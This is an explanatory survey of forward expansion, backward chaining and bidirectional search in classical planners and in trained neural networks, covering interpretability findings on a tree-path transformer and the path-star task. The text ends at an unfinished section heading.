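# Forward expansion and backward chaining in learned planners

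## Forward, backward and bidirectional search, and how each would show inside a network

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. A state may be a robot's position, the arrangement of a puzzle or a junction on a road map. A planner can build the sequence from either end or both. Forward expansion starts at the current state and repeatedly adds the states reachable in one more step. Backward chaining starts at the goal and repeatedly finds what must come just before, until it reaches the current state. Bidirectional search extends one chain from the current state and another from the goal until they meet.

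The designer of a hand-written planner chooses the direction of search. Helmert's (2008) university lecture course, *AI Planning*, lists this choice first, ahead of whether the search handles single states or sets of them. Nobody makes that choice for a neural network that learns to plan. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs are good, and researchers have to find out afterwards what procedure the weights carry out. They have done so, at least in part, for transformers that find paths in graphs, agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, maze solvers, a chess network and language models that write verse, and they have reported both forward and backward chaining. The procedure matters in practice because a method that works over six steps may fail over twelve. It also matters for AI safety, where "mesa-optimization" means training that produces a network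 which itself searches for ways to reach an objective. Direction is relevant there because a planner that works back from a goal must presumably hold some representation of it.

### What each direction costs

For example, a planner might start at the root of a tree in which every node above the bottom level has three children. The goal is on the bottom level, six hops (edges) away. A node's children are its successors, the states one step after it, and its parent is its predecessor, the state one step before it.

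Forward expansion from the root reaches 3 nodes after one hop, 9 after two, then 27, 81, 243 and 729. If the goal is the last node visited, the search has visited all 1,092 nodes below the root. Backward chaining from the goal visits only 6, because each node has exactly one parent. A search's frontier is the set of nodes it has reached and will extend next. The frontier grows to hundreds of nodes in the forward search but is always a single node in the backward search.

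This difference comes from the branching factor, the average number of successors (for a forward search) or predecessors (for a backward one) of a state. With branching factor *b* and depth *d*, a search may visit *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* states. Here *b* is 3 going down and 1 going up. Which direction requires less searching depends on the structure of the problem. A river system is the same tree with the arrows reversed. Each spring has only one route to the sea, but hundreds of springs feed the river's mouth, so a planner looking for the route from a given spring to the mouth should search forward.

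Many problems branch in both directions. If every state has three successors and three predecessors, a search to depth 6 from either end may visit 1,092 states. Two searches to depth 3 visit 39 each, or 78 in total, a fourteenth as many. In the original tree, though, searching from both ends would be worse than climbing all the way, because the downward half would visit up to 39 nodes and the upward half 3, while the full climb would visit only 6. *Bi-Directional and Heuristic Search in Path Problems* (Pohl, 1969) generalizes the comparison. For a goal at distance *h*, forward search visits roughly the number of nodes within *h* of the start, backward search the number of nodes from which the goal is within *h*, and bidirectional search the sum of those two counts at distance *h*/2.

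### Forward search and regression

Classical planning methods grew out of the attempt to search among descriptions of a robot's situation, each a long list of facts. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planner for the robot at the Stanford Research Institute in which every action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it), an add list (facts that it makes true) and a delete list (facts that may no longer hold). Facts on neither list stay as they were, so the planner doesn't have to prove after each step that unaffected objects, such as furniture, are still in place.

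Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Heuristic Search Planner 2.0*, use these lists to define forward search in what they call the progression space. An action is applicable in a state if the state contains all its preconditions. Applying it removes the deleted facts and adds the new ones. The search succeeds when it reaches a state that contains every fact in the goal. Nilsson and Fikes considered searching this way, applying every applicable action to the initial state and then to each of its descendants, but rejected it. They expected that a robot would often have many applicable actions, most of them pointless, and that the tree of states would grow too large to be useful.

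Regression is backward chaining over the same lists. Let *g* be the set of facts still to be achieved. An action is relevant if it adds part of *g* and deletes none of it. If a relevant action comes last in the plan, the facts that must hold just before it are *g* minus what the action adds, plus the action's preconditions. The planner takes this set as its new subgoal and repeats the process until the current state contains every fact in the subgoal.

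For example, a robot is in room A, a box is in room B, and the goal is "box in C". Pushing the box from B to C requires "box in B" and "robot in B". It adds "box in C" and "robot in C" and deletes the two facts it required. The push is relevant, and regressing the goal through it gives the subgoal set "box in B, robot in B". Walking from A to B requires "robot in A" and adds "robot in B". Regressing through the walk gives "box in B, robot in A", and both are already true. The plan is to walk and then push, reading from the last subgoal to the first.

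In the chapter *Planning with Certainty* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth define regression as a search among subgoals linked by actions, and consider it often more efficient than forward search. Unlike the states in forward search, a subgoal fixes some facts and leaves the rest open, which causes most of the difficulties with regression. For example, "box in C" gives no position for the robot, so it stands for every state in which the box is in C.

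Some subgoals describe situations that cannot exist. If the goal above is changed to "box in C, robot in A", the push from B to C still passes the relevance test, since it adds the first fact and deletes neither. Regressing through it gives "robot in A, box in B, robot in B", which puts the robot in two rooms at once, and the planner may spend a long time trying to reach this state. Alcázar and Torralba (2015), in *A Reminder about Invariants*, use the robot in two places as their example of mutually exclusive facts, and call a state spurious if it cannot belong to any solution. A forward search never produces such an impossible combination, because it starts from a real state and applies real actions.

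Subgoals also overlap. *Analyzing the Impact of Partial States on Duplicate Detection* (Alcázar, Fernández and Borrajo, 2014) describes a delivery problem in which the planner has already dealt with "truck at A, package at A" and then generates "truck at A, package at A, second truck at A". The new subgoal is a special case of the old one, so the planner could drop it. But planners usually detect repeats by looking for an exact match in a table, which would miss this one, and a useless search tree of exponential size may grow from it. A goal may also have a great many predecessors. A huge number of chess positions count as checkmate, so a search back from "checkmate" begins with an enormous set.

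Alcázar and colleagues ran a forward and a backward version of one planner on the 280 benchmark problems of a 2011 planning competition, after adding repairs to the backward version for impossible and overlapping subgoals. Forward search solved 219 problems and backward search solved 129, but the gap varied widely by domain. On a bartending domain, forward search solved 19 of 20 problems and backward search solved none; on Sokoban, forward search solved 19 and backward search 11; on a floor-painting domain, backward search solved all 20 and forward search only 7. Once the repairs had filled in the missing facts, overlapping subgoals mattered less than the literature had supposed. Well before this, according to *Revisiting Regression in Planning* by Alcázar, Borrajo and colleagues, researchers had spent a decade on forward search and largely abandoned backward search.

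When a trained network chains backward, the significance of that result depends on which of these difficulties its task contained. In a graph whose nodes are the states, a goal is one node, its predecessors are also complete states, and no subgoals are impossible or overlap. If the graph is a tree, each node also has at most one predecessor. Backward chaining is easiest under these conditions, so success there is weak evidence that the same network design could regress a goal such as "box in C".

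### Means-ends analysis

The original STRIPS planner used means-ends analysis rather than pure regression, although textbooks often present STRIPS and regression together. The method came from the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw began in the late 1950s. The planner compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an action that would reduce it. If the action's preconditions do not yet hold, achieving them becomes a subproblem, which the planner handles in the same way. Once the action is applicable, the planner applies it and compares the resulting state with the original goal again.

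Nilsson and Fikes represented a state as a set of logical sentences and used a theorem prover to define the "difference" between a state and the goal. The prover tries to derive the goal from the current facts. If the proof succeeds, there is no difference. If it stalls, the unproved remainder is the difference, and an action is relevant if its effects would let the proof continue.

Regression and means-ends analysis are easy to confuse because both reason from ends to means, but they choose actions differently. In pure regression, the subgoal alone determines which actions are candidates, and the current state only determines when to stop (unless the planner also ranks the candidates by estimated distance). In means-ends analysis, the current state affects every choice. Suppose the goal is "box in C, robot in A". If the box and the robot are both in C, only the robot is out of place, so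 the planner picks the walk from C to A. If the box is in B and the robot is in A, only the box is out of place, so it picks the push. Regression would start from the same list of relevant actions in both cases because the goal is the same.

The second of these situations also shows that means-ends analysis need not find the steps of a plan in order from either end. The planner first picks the push, which needs the robot in B, so it then adds the walk from A to B. After applying both, it compares the result with the goal, finds that the robot is now in C, and adds the walk back to A. It has found the middle step, then the first, then the last. Nilsson and Fikes presented this as an advantage, since an action that looks relevant may belong anywhere in the finished plan. They claimed that their strategy combined many of the advantages of forward and backward search.

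### Searching from both ends

George Dantzig and T. A. J. Nicholson had each proposed finding shortest paths by searching from both ends before Pohl developed the theory in his dissertation. He pictured a red amoeba at the start and a blue one at the goal. Each splits at every node to send one offspring down each edge, with the red ones following edges forward and the blue ones following them in reverse, all at a steady speed. The first red and blue amoebas to meet have covered the shortest path between them. If the blue speed is zero, the procedure is forward search, and if the red speed is zero, it is backward search. All three methods are therefore the same algorithm with different rules for which frontier to extend next, and Pohl proved that the answer is correct under any such rule. He recommended extending whichever frontier holds fewer nodes. In the tree with three children per node,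 the upward search would soon do nearly all the extending under that rule.

The hard part of bidirectional search is deciding when to stop. Early versions stopped at the first node that both searches had settled, but that node may not lie on the shortest path when edges differ in length. Suppose one route from start to goal passes through a single node, with edges of length 5 and 5, and another passes through two nodes, with edges of length 3, 3 and 3. If each search settles the nearest nodes first, both will settle the single middle node at distance 5 before either settles its farther node on the other route. Stopping there gives a path of length 10, although the other route has length 9. A correct algorithm makes one more comparison before returning a path.

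When goals are partial descriptions, it is hard even to tell whether the two searches have met, because the forward frontier holds complete states and the backward frontier holds sets of them. Alcázar and colleagues built planners that could detect a meeting, but found that doing so did not help. A planner that alternated between forward and backward search without checking whether they had met solved 228 of the 280 problems, and with the check it solved 227. The two searches had usually explored different parts of the problem and seldom met before one of them had almost finished. The small gain over forward search alone came from having two methods to try.

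### Looking inside a network

Researchers can print out the frontier of a hand-written planner, but they have to infer a network's frontier from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They use the same few tools for this in nearly all the work on learned planners.

Many of the networks are transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words or, in a graph problem, node labels. It holds a list of numbers for each position in the sequence and revises these lists in a series of layers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) write the new list that a layer produces at a position as the sum of the old list, the output of the attention heads, and the output of a small network that works on that position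 alone. People call this running total the residual stream, and later layers can read what earlier layers added to it.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head scores how well the content at each available position matches the current position's query, then copies over a blend of information from the best matches. A single head can therefore carry out one lookup, such as finding the edge that ends at a given node and fetching the node where that edge begins, which is one step of backward chaining. A head can also find the edge that begins at the given node and fetch the node where it ends, which is one step of forward expansion, since the design of a head favours neither direction.

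Other learned planners are recurrent, meaning they apply the same layers repeatedly instead of stacking more layers. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban. The agent runs three rounds of computation before each move and can carry an unfinished plan over to the next move.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. It computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. If a probe can identify from the fourth layer which node lies three hops above the goal, then that layer holds the information in an accessible form. However, the probe may be computing the fact rather than reading it. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their main probes tiny (160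 weights each, reading a single square of the board) and by training matching probes on the raw board, which did far worse. Even a careful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

To find out whether a network uses some information, a researcher has to intervene in its computation. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one problem, saves a component's activations, and substitutes them for that component's activations in a run on a second problem. If the output moves from the second problem's answer towards the first's, the component carries information that affects the answer. Brinkmann and colleagues measure this shift by the difference between the network's scores for the two answers.

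Causal scrubbing tests a specific claim about what a component represents, whereas patching finds that the component matters. Suppose the claim is that a certain head writes down the node three hops above the goal, and nothing else of importance. Replacing the head's output with its output from a different tree that has the same node three hops above its goal should then not worsen the model's predictions. The score is (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (model loss − random loss), where loss measures how badly a model predicts. It is 1 if the swap leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if the network does no better than guessing after the swap, so a high score supports the claim. For example, with a made-up random loss of 2.8, model loss of 0.1 and scrubbed loss of 0.4, the score would be 2.4 / 2.7, or about 0.89.

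Bush and colleagues combine these tools into a procedure that can be used on any learned planner. They probe for facts that a plan would need, track how those facts form during the computation, and then change them to see whether the planner's behaviour changes too. The second step bears most directly on search direction, because the direction of a search is the order in which its steps happen.

### The trace each method would leave

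If the nodes on the six-hop path are n0 (the start) to n6 (the goal), a researcher can probe for each of them, and for nodes off the path, after every layer or round. The search methods should produce different probe results. They should also respond differently if the researcher changes only the goal or only the start.

| Method | What appears first | Order of the intermediate states | If the goal changes | If the start changes |
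|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward expansion | Successors of the start, on and off the path | n1, n2, n3 and so on, each along with the other nodes at its depth | The reached set stays the same until the search meets a goal | Everything changes from the first step |
| Backward chaining | The goal, then its predecessor | n5, n4, n3, n2, n1 | Everything changes from the first step | Only the stopping point changes |
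| Bidirectional search | The neighbours of both ends | n1 with n5, n2 with n4, then n3 | The half that grows from the goal changes, and so does the join | The half that grows from the start changes, and so does the join |
| Means-ends analysis | A difference between start and goal | The step that removes the difference, then the steps that it needs | The first step chosen may change | The first step chosen may change |

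Interfering with the search halfway through also helps distinguish the methods. In a forward search over the tree, deleting n2 from the frontier would remove its 120 descendants, including the goal, and the network should fail. Deleting a sibling of n2 would remove another 120 nodes without changing the answer. In a backward climb, the sibling never appears, so it can't be deleted, but overwriting n4 with a node from another branch would send the rest of the climb up that branch. The most informative place to interfere with a bidirectional search is the middle, where blocking n3 should leave two sound half-paths that fail to join. The plans that Bush and colleagues decoded from their Sokoban agent look somewhat bidirectional, with some stretches growing forward from a box and others backward from a target.

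The count of 1,092 nodes against 6 measures time only on a machine that handles one node at a time. A transformer works on all its positions at once, and so does a recurrent network that keeps a patch of activations for every square of a board. If such a network can extend its whole frontier in a single layer or round, forward expansion and backward chaining each take six rounds over six hops. The wide frontier then takes more storage but no more time. Bidirectional search takes three rounds, which helps a network with few layers. Speed alone would therefore not force such a network to chain backward through a tree, though limited storage might, and showing that would need different evidence.

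Two cautions apply to every entry in the table. The layer where a probe first succeeds is where a fact becomes easy to read, but the network may have represented it earlier in a form that a linear probe misses. The network may also use none of these methods and instead have learned a rule of thumb, such as preferring the child with more descendants, that gives the right first move often enough that its behavior looks like search.

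### Direction of search and direction of information flow

When a forward search reaches the goal, it has established only that a path exists, and the planner still needs the first move. The standard remedy is to record, for each node, the predecessor from which the search reached it, and then to trace these records back from the goal. In a nine-node example that Pohl works through with Dijkstra's method, a forward search for shortest paths, the search halts on reaching node 9 and then follows the records from 9 to 6, to 3, to 2, to 1. This traceback visits the states in exactly the order that backward chaining would. If a network worked this way, a researcher who probed only its later layers would see the path appear from the goal back to the start, and could easily conclude that the network was chaining backward. The evidence against that conclusion would be in the earlier layers, where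 nodes off the path had already appeared.

A forward search can also find the first move without tracing the path back from the goal. Each node can pass on the label of the root's child through which the search reached it, so that the goal's position ends up holding the first move. The path then never appears in reverse, and a probe should find this label spreading down the tree one level at a time.

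Value backup raises the same issue in games. To back up values is to update the estimated worth of a state from the worth of the states that follow it. Say a player may move left or right, and one more move then ends the game: the left branch leads to endings worth 3 and 5, the right branch to endings worth 2 and 9. Forward expansion generates the two first moves and then the four endings. Backup makes the left move worth 5 and the right move worth 9, and the player goes right. Content has passed from later states to earlier ones, and patching the activations for the ending worth 9 would change the first move. Yet no chain ever started from a goal, and it would be odd to call any one of the four endings "the goal" before the comparison was over. (Value iteration, which repeats such backups over all states until the values settle, is a harder case to classify, since the values can spread outward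 from a goal one hop per round.)

Information flow describes which positions in a network pass content to which others, and it can run from later moves to earlier ones with or without a search back from the goal. In a transformer that writes text, each position can read only from itself and earlier positions, so content moves only from left to right. Brinkmann and colleagues give their network a list of a tree's edges, then the goal, then the root, and have it write the path from the root. A backward search from the goal has to take place at or after the goal token, through lookups into the edge list before it, while a forward search from the root would have to begin later, at the root token. Diagrams of which position attends to which would show arrows pointing the same way in both cases. Telling the two searches apart requires knowing which node each lookup fetched, and in what order.

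## A transformer that finds paths in trees by climbing from the goal

In 2024, Brinkmann and colleagues gave an early and unusually complete account of backward chaining in a trained network. They trained a small transformer to find paths in trees, then worked out layer by layer how it did so.

Each problem was a random binary tree (each node has at most two children) with 16 numbered nodes. The prompt listed the tree's 15 edges in shuffled order, followed by the goal and then the root. The goal was always a leaf (a node without children). The network had to write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. In an example from Brinkmann and colleagues, the root is 10, the goal is 9, and the correct output is 3, 1, 15, 9.

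The network had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it reportedly reached 99.7% accuracy on 15,000 new trees. Memorization can't explain this, because the training set covered only a tiny fraction of the possible trees.

The first move is the hardest. In a smaller tree with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 3→5 and 5→6, a path from the root, 1, to the goal, 6, could start by going to 2 or 3. The root's two edges aren't enough to determine which is right. If the last edge were 2→6 instead of 5→6, the root would have the same two edges, but the right first move would be 2 rather than 3. The network therefore has to connect the goal to one of the root's children before it writes anything, and it has only six layers to do this.

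### One edge per layer

Layer 1 gathers the information that later layers use. The prompt gives each edge as two tokens, the source node and then the target node, so the position of the 6 in "5→6" at first holds no information about the 5. The head in layer 1 copies each source into the position of its target, which then holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal into the last position of the prompt, which contains the root and is where the network must produce its first move.

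From layer 2 onwards, each head climbs one step up the tree from the node that the previous layer fetched. Brinkmann and colleagues call these "deduction heads", by analogy with the induction heads that other researchers had found in language models. After "A B … A", an induction head supplies B, while a deduction head supplies A after "A B … B". A deduction head can do this only because layer 1 has stored A and B at the same position, which lets the head match on B and copy A.

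In the small tree, the last position of the prompt goes through these steps:

| Layer | Lookup | Node fetched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal named in the prompt | 6 |
| 2 | The edge that ends at 6 | 5 |
| 3 | The edge that ends at 5 | 3 |
| 4 | The edge that ends at 3 | 1 |

The path starts at 1, so the network writes 3, the node fetched just before 1, as the first move. This token becomes the new last position. The climb then starts again from 6 and reaches 3 after two lookups, so the next move is 5. Each climb is one edge shorter than the one before, so the final climb takes one lookup, and the network writes 6.

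Layer 1 only prepares for the lookups, which leaves five layers to perform them, so a single climb can cover at most five edges. On shorter paths, some heads have nothing left to look up. For example, when the root is four edges above the goal, the head in layer 6 does not act as a deduction head.

### Evidence for the climb

Linear probes support the account of layer 1. Brinkmann and colleagues scored them by F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. A probe for the complete edge at its target's position scored 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. At the source's position, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, as expected, because the source comes before the target in the prompt and a position receives no information from later tokens. The score for a probe for the goal at the positions where the network writes the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

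The mechanism in the first two layers is also visible in the weights. The matrix that sets layer 2's attention scores matches a node with edges that end at it. Brinkmann and colleagues could not extend this analysis to later layers, because each layer also contains a small feed-forward network that transforms the attention heads' output. The evidence for layers 3 to 6 comes mainly from causal scrubbing.

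They tested the claim that the head in layer *l* writes the node *l* − 1 edges above the goal. In the small tree, the head in layer 3 should write node 3. For paths of up to five edges, replacing each head's output with its output from other trees that had the same node at that height preserved close to 100% of the network's performance. For longer paths, the claim still described most of what the heads in the first four layers did. The heads in layers 5 and 6 behaved differently, and swapping their outputs made the network give wrong answers with high confidence.

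These results also count against the possibility that the model searches forward first and then traces the path back from the goal, which would fetch the nodes in the same order. The climb begins in layer 2, and the only earlier layer joins edges and copies the goal, so no layer is available for a forward search beforehand. A forward search would also record nothing useful, since each node in a tree has only one incoming edge and the prompt already lists it.

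### Paths longer than five edges

A tree with 16 nodes can contain a path of 15 edges, three times what one climb can cover. The network handles long paths by running additional climbs at other positions in the prompt, which Brinkmann and colleagues call "register tokens". Some are commas, which carry no information about the tree. Others are source nodes, which the network no longer needs in their original positions once layer 1 has copied them. In layer 1, each register token receives some node, and the network climbs from that node over the next few layers, in parallel with the main climb from the goal.

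The last layers then join the pieces of the path. Suppose the path runs from n0 to the goal, n8. By layer 4, the main climb has fetched n7, n6 and n5. If a register token started at n5, it has by then fetched n4, n3 and n2. Because both stretches include n5, the last position can copy the register's stretch and move up three edges at once. A register token that started at n2 could supply n1 and n0.

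To check that the registers hold such stretches, Brinkmann and colleagues used the attention patterns to work out which stretch each register should contain, then trained a probe to read it from the activations after layer 4. The probe reached an F1 of 92.82 out of 100. They then replaced the activations at the register positions with those from another tree, testing only moves where the current node had more than one child. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a marked effect beyond that. The network evidently uses the registers when a single climb from the goal is too short to reach the current node.

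The registers sit in the edge list, which comes before the goal in the prompt, so their starting nodes cannot depend on the goal. Across 1,000 trees, the register at position 36 started from node 6 most of the time. It used another node if 6 was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list. Brinkmann and colleagues traced these starting points to the learned weights, which match particular positions with particular nodes. The registers thus collect stretches of path, and the network uses whichever ones connect. They move from each node to its predecessor, but only the climb at the last position starts from the goal and is backward chaining in the full sense.

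Nobody has yet traced the circuit that does the merging. If every layer could double the length of the known stretches, four doublings would be enough for 15 edges. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) raise such doubling as a possibility in principle in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports a related kind of merging in general graphs, where each node accumulates the set of nodes reachable from it.

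### A one-step lookahead

The network also does a little forward expansion. The heads in the last two layers pick out the children of the current node and favour those that are not leaves. A probe for the current node's children scored 0 out of 100 after layer 4, 47.88 after layer 5 and 98.20 after layer 6. Scores for whether those children were leaves rose to 95.76.

The heads do this by adding up a score for each node. They attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its source and lowers the score of its target. They also lower the score of each node already on the path. In the small tree, when the current node is 1, the heads ignore 1→2 and 1→3 and attend to 3→4, 3→5 and 5→6. If each change is one point, node 3 gains two, node 5 gains one and loses one, nodes 4 and 6 lose one each, and node 2 stays at zero. Node 3 has the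 highest score, which is the right answer.

But the tally doesn't depend on the goal. If the goal were 2, the tally would still favour 3, and the network would need to climb from 2 to choose the right move.

This rule of thumb works best on long paths. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes. With only two nodes off the path, a wrong turn usually leads straight to a leaf. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing but left intact the contributions of the registers and the lookahead through the last two layers, they recovered most of the network's performance at all path lengths. Backward chaining accounts for nearly everything the network does on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the network combines the main climb from the goal with the path segments from the registers and the lookahead.

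### Replication and limits

Maltoni and Ferrara reran the experiment from the published code and data and found two problems. The original paper describes its accuracy as the share of complete paths the network got right, but the code counted individual tokens, which is a more lenient test. The program that generated the trees also left a clue in the node numbers. It built the path to the goal first and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order, so every edge that started at a node off the path ran from a lower number to a higher one. A network could have used this to rule out edges without following them.

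The clue strongly affected accuracy in a variant of the task where the network only had to answer whether the goal was reachable after one edge was removed. The network was right 80–90% of the time on the original trees, but only about 50–60% of the time after Maltoni and Ferrara removed the bias, when guessing would give 50%. The path-writing network didn't depend on the clue like this. It got 99.9% of whole paths right on the corrected trees, and Maltoni and Ferrara confirmed that it climbed from the goal. They also dropped the original prompts' separate tokens for a node as source and as target, and found them unnecessary. Their methods were observational, however, so the causal evidence still comes from the original study.

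The network's learning order also fits a climb from the goal. Early in training, it was much more accurate on nodes close to the goal, which require only a short climb, than on nodes near the root. It later improved on nodes farther from the goal until its accuracy was roughly equal across nodes.

Several features of the task made climbing easy. In a tree, each lookup has a single answer, and a long enough climb always reaches the root. In a general graph, a node may have several predecessors, some of which may be unreachable from the start. A deduction head would then find several matching edges and copy a blend of their sources. The prompt also specifies the goal, so the network doesn't have to infer it.

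Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists, but their detailed analysis used lists in backward order, with the edges at the leaves first and those at the root last. Their preliminary observations on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens. The order probably matters most for the registers, since a register can only climb along edges that come before it in the prompt.

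### Learning to write the climb out

Maltoni and Ferrara also trained a two-layer network with no feed-forward parts on the same trees. It reached only 54% when it had to write the path from root to leaf, but 99.7% after two passes through the data when it wrote the path from leaf to root. In leaf-to-root order, each new node takes one lookup, and the network can read the previous lookup's result from its own output, so it no longer has to fit the whole climb inside its layers.

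Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that training can produce a network that climbs a tree from the goal. Their transformer has one layer and writes out its intermediate steps. They study two tasks: writing the path from the goal to the root, and writing it from the root to the goal.

A single attention head can climb from the goal to the root. Each edge in the input is a column of numbers, with the parent's vector above the child's. The head compares the current node with the child in every column and copies the matching column. On the small tree, it starts with 6 and writes the edge 5→6, then uses 5 to find 3→5 and 3 to find 1→3.

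The head scores nodes *i* and *j* as *a*ᵢᵀ*B* *a*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢ is the vector for node *i* and *B* is a trainable matrix. The proof first shows that if the node vectors are linearly independent, some *B* makes this score α when *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. The softmax function then gives each column a weight proportional to *e* raised to its score. The small tree has seven columns at the first step (five edges, plus one each for the root and the goal), so the correct edge gets weight *e*^α / (*e*^α + 6). That is about 0.96 for α = 5 and 0.9997 for α = 10. As α grows, the output approaches the exact path on any tree.

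Yang and colleagues use two heads to produce the path from root to goal. The network first writes the path from the goal up to the root, then writes it again in reverse. On the small tree it would write the pairs 6–5, 5–3 and 3–1, followed by 1–3, 3–5 and 5–6. One head finds the next pair, and the second controls a flag that marks the current stage. The input contains a column that pairs the root with a blank and carries the flag for the second stage. When the climb reaches the root, this column matches and the second head copies its flag. The network then retraces the pairs it has already written.

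Gradient descent, starting with all trainable weights at zero, provably drives the training error below any chosen small level ε. The number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε for the goal-to-root task and as 1/ε^(3/2) for the two-stage task. During training, the scores between matching nodes grow while those between different nodes stay small, much as in the hand-built solution. With enough training, the error also becomes small on any given tree whose node labels come from the training vocabulary, including trees of other shapes and sizes.

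These results need strong assumptions. The training trees are perfect binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. The node vectors are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others). Only the parts of the heads that set the attention scores are trainable, while the parts that determine what they copy are fixed in advance. The analysis also uses the average error over all possible training trees instead of a finite sample, and for the two-stage task it requires large trees and a small learning rate. Yang and colleagues also ran small experiments with finite batches and tested on 1,024 trees whose nodes had up to three children. The test error also fell towards zero in these experiments.

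The network in the proof learns to chain backward because its training examples spell out the whole climb from goal to root, so the proof is a limited explanation of why networks chain in that direction. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, the examples contained only the path from the root to the goal, yet the network still learned to climb. The theorem also has no counterpart to the registers or the merging, because a network that writes down its steps can climb for as long as the path requires.

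The input format is also part of the reason a single layer is enough. Yang and colleagues supply each edge as one column, whereas the network of Brinkmann and colleagues has to use its first layer to join the parts of each edge. If each edge were split into separate tokens, a comparable network would need two layers, one to join the tokens and one to do the lookups. Maltoni and Ferrara's network, which learned to write from leaf to root, also has two layers.

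In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) object that trees largely remove the need for search, since there is at most one path between any two nodes. They study directed graphs with branches, cycles and dead ends, and prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search. This method starts at the root, moves to an unvisited child, and returns to the parent when there is none. On the small tree it might write 2, 1, 3, 4, 3, 5, 6, with two retreats from dead ends. The first layer joins the edge tokens. In the second layer, one head scores unvisited children and another gives the parent a lower score.

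Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer by hand and train part of the second on a single specially designed graph, relabelled in every possible way. They prove that the network's error then shrinks towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. This time the network searches forward, but as with the trees, the examples determine its direction.

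## How the order of writing a path decides whether a model learns it

Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer network learned to write tree paths far better from leaf to root than from root to leaf. The "path-star" task isolates this effect. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed it in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) as a minimal planning problem on which ordinary language-model training fails. The task uses a graph in which several arms of equal length leave one start node and never meet. The prompt lists the edges in shuffled order, followed by the start and the goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model must write the arm that ends at the goal.

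*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives an example with three arms: 4→8→2→7, 4→9→1→3 and 4→5→10→6. If the goal is 7, the correct output is 4, 8, 2, 7. A planner could expand forward along all three arms until one reached 7. It could also chain backward from 7 to 2, 8 and 4, which involves no choices because no node has more than one predecessor.

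### Why only the first step is hard

When the model writes the path from the start, the only difficult token is 8. Node 4 has three successors, and its edges don't show which one leads to 7. From 8 onward, each node has a single successor, so the rest is easy and the model can ignore the goal.

Language models usually learn by "teacher forcing", in which the model predicts each token of a training example from the correct earlier tokens. When it learns to write 2, it is given the correct 8 and only has to find the edge that begins at 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, only the first step still trains it to find the route back from the goal.

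A long chain of operations is hard to learn when the only training signal is a single token. Suppose the model needs *l* successive lookups to get from the goal to the first step, and could use any of *C* candidate operations for each. There are *C*^*l* combinations, or 10,000 for ten candidates and four lookups. If any one operation is wrong, the final answer is no better than a guess, so partly correct combinations give the model no guidance in its search. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge a gap in this argument, because the path-star task uses the same lookup every time, and a model already inclined to repeat one operation would have only *C* options to try.

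Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones). Gradient-based training is notoriously bad at parity because changing any one bit flips the answer, so knowing only part of the string doesn't help.

### Start first and goal first

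Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs in each setting: GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text; and Mamba, a recurrent network. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs but different labels. The table shows the percentage of paths that each transformer got entirely right.

| Arms × nodes per path | Guessing | GPT-Mini, start first | GPT-Mini, goal first | GPT-2 Large, start first | GPT-2 Large, goal first |
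|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 49.8 | 99.7 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.1 | 99.8 | 49.2 | 99.9 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 100 | 19.4 | 99.6 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 8.1 | 99.8 | 10.3 | 99.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 99.9 |

With up to ten arms, every model that wrote the path from the start chose an arm at random, so its chance of picking the right one was about 1 in *d* for *d* arms. To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step. The models then followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

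Writing the path from the goal removes the hard step, since the prompt names the first token and each later token takes a single lookup. Mamba's results were similar to GPT-Mini's. When writing the goal first, it scored between 96.2% and 99.5% with up to ten arms and zero with twenty. The two models trained from scratch failed at twenty arms in both orders, so writing order can't explain that failure.

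### The dispute over the cause

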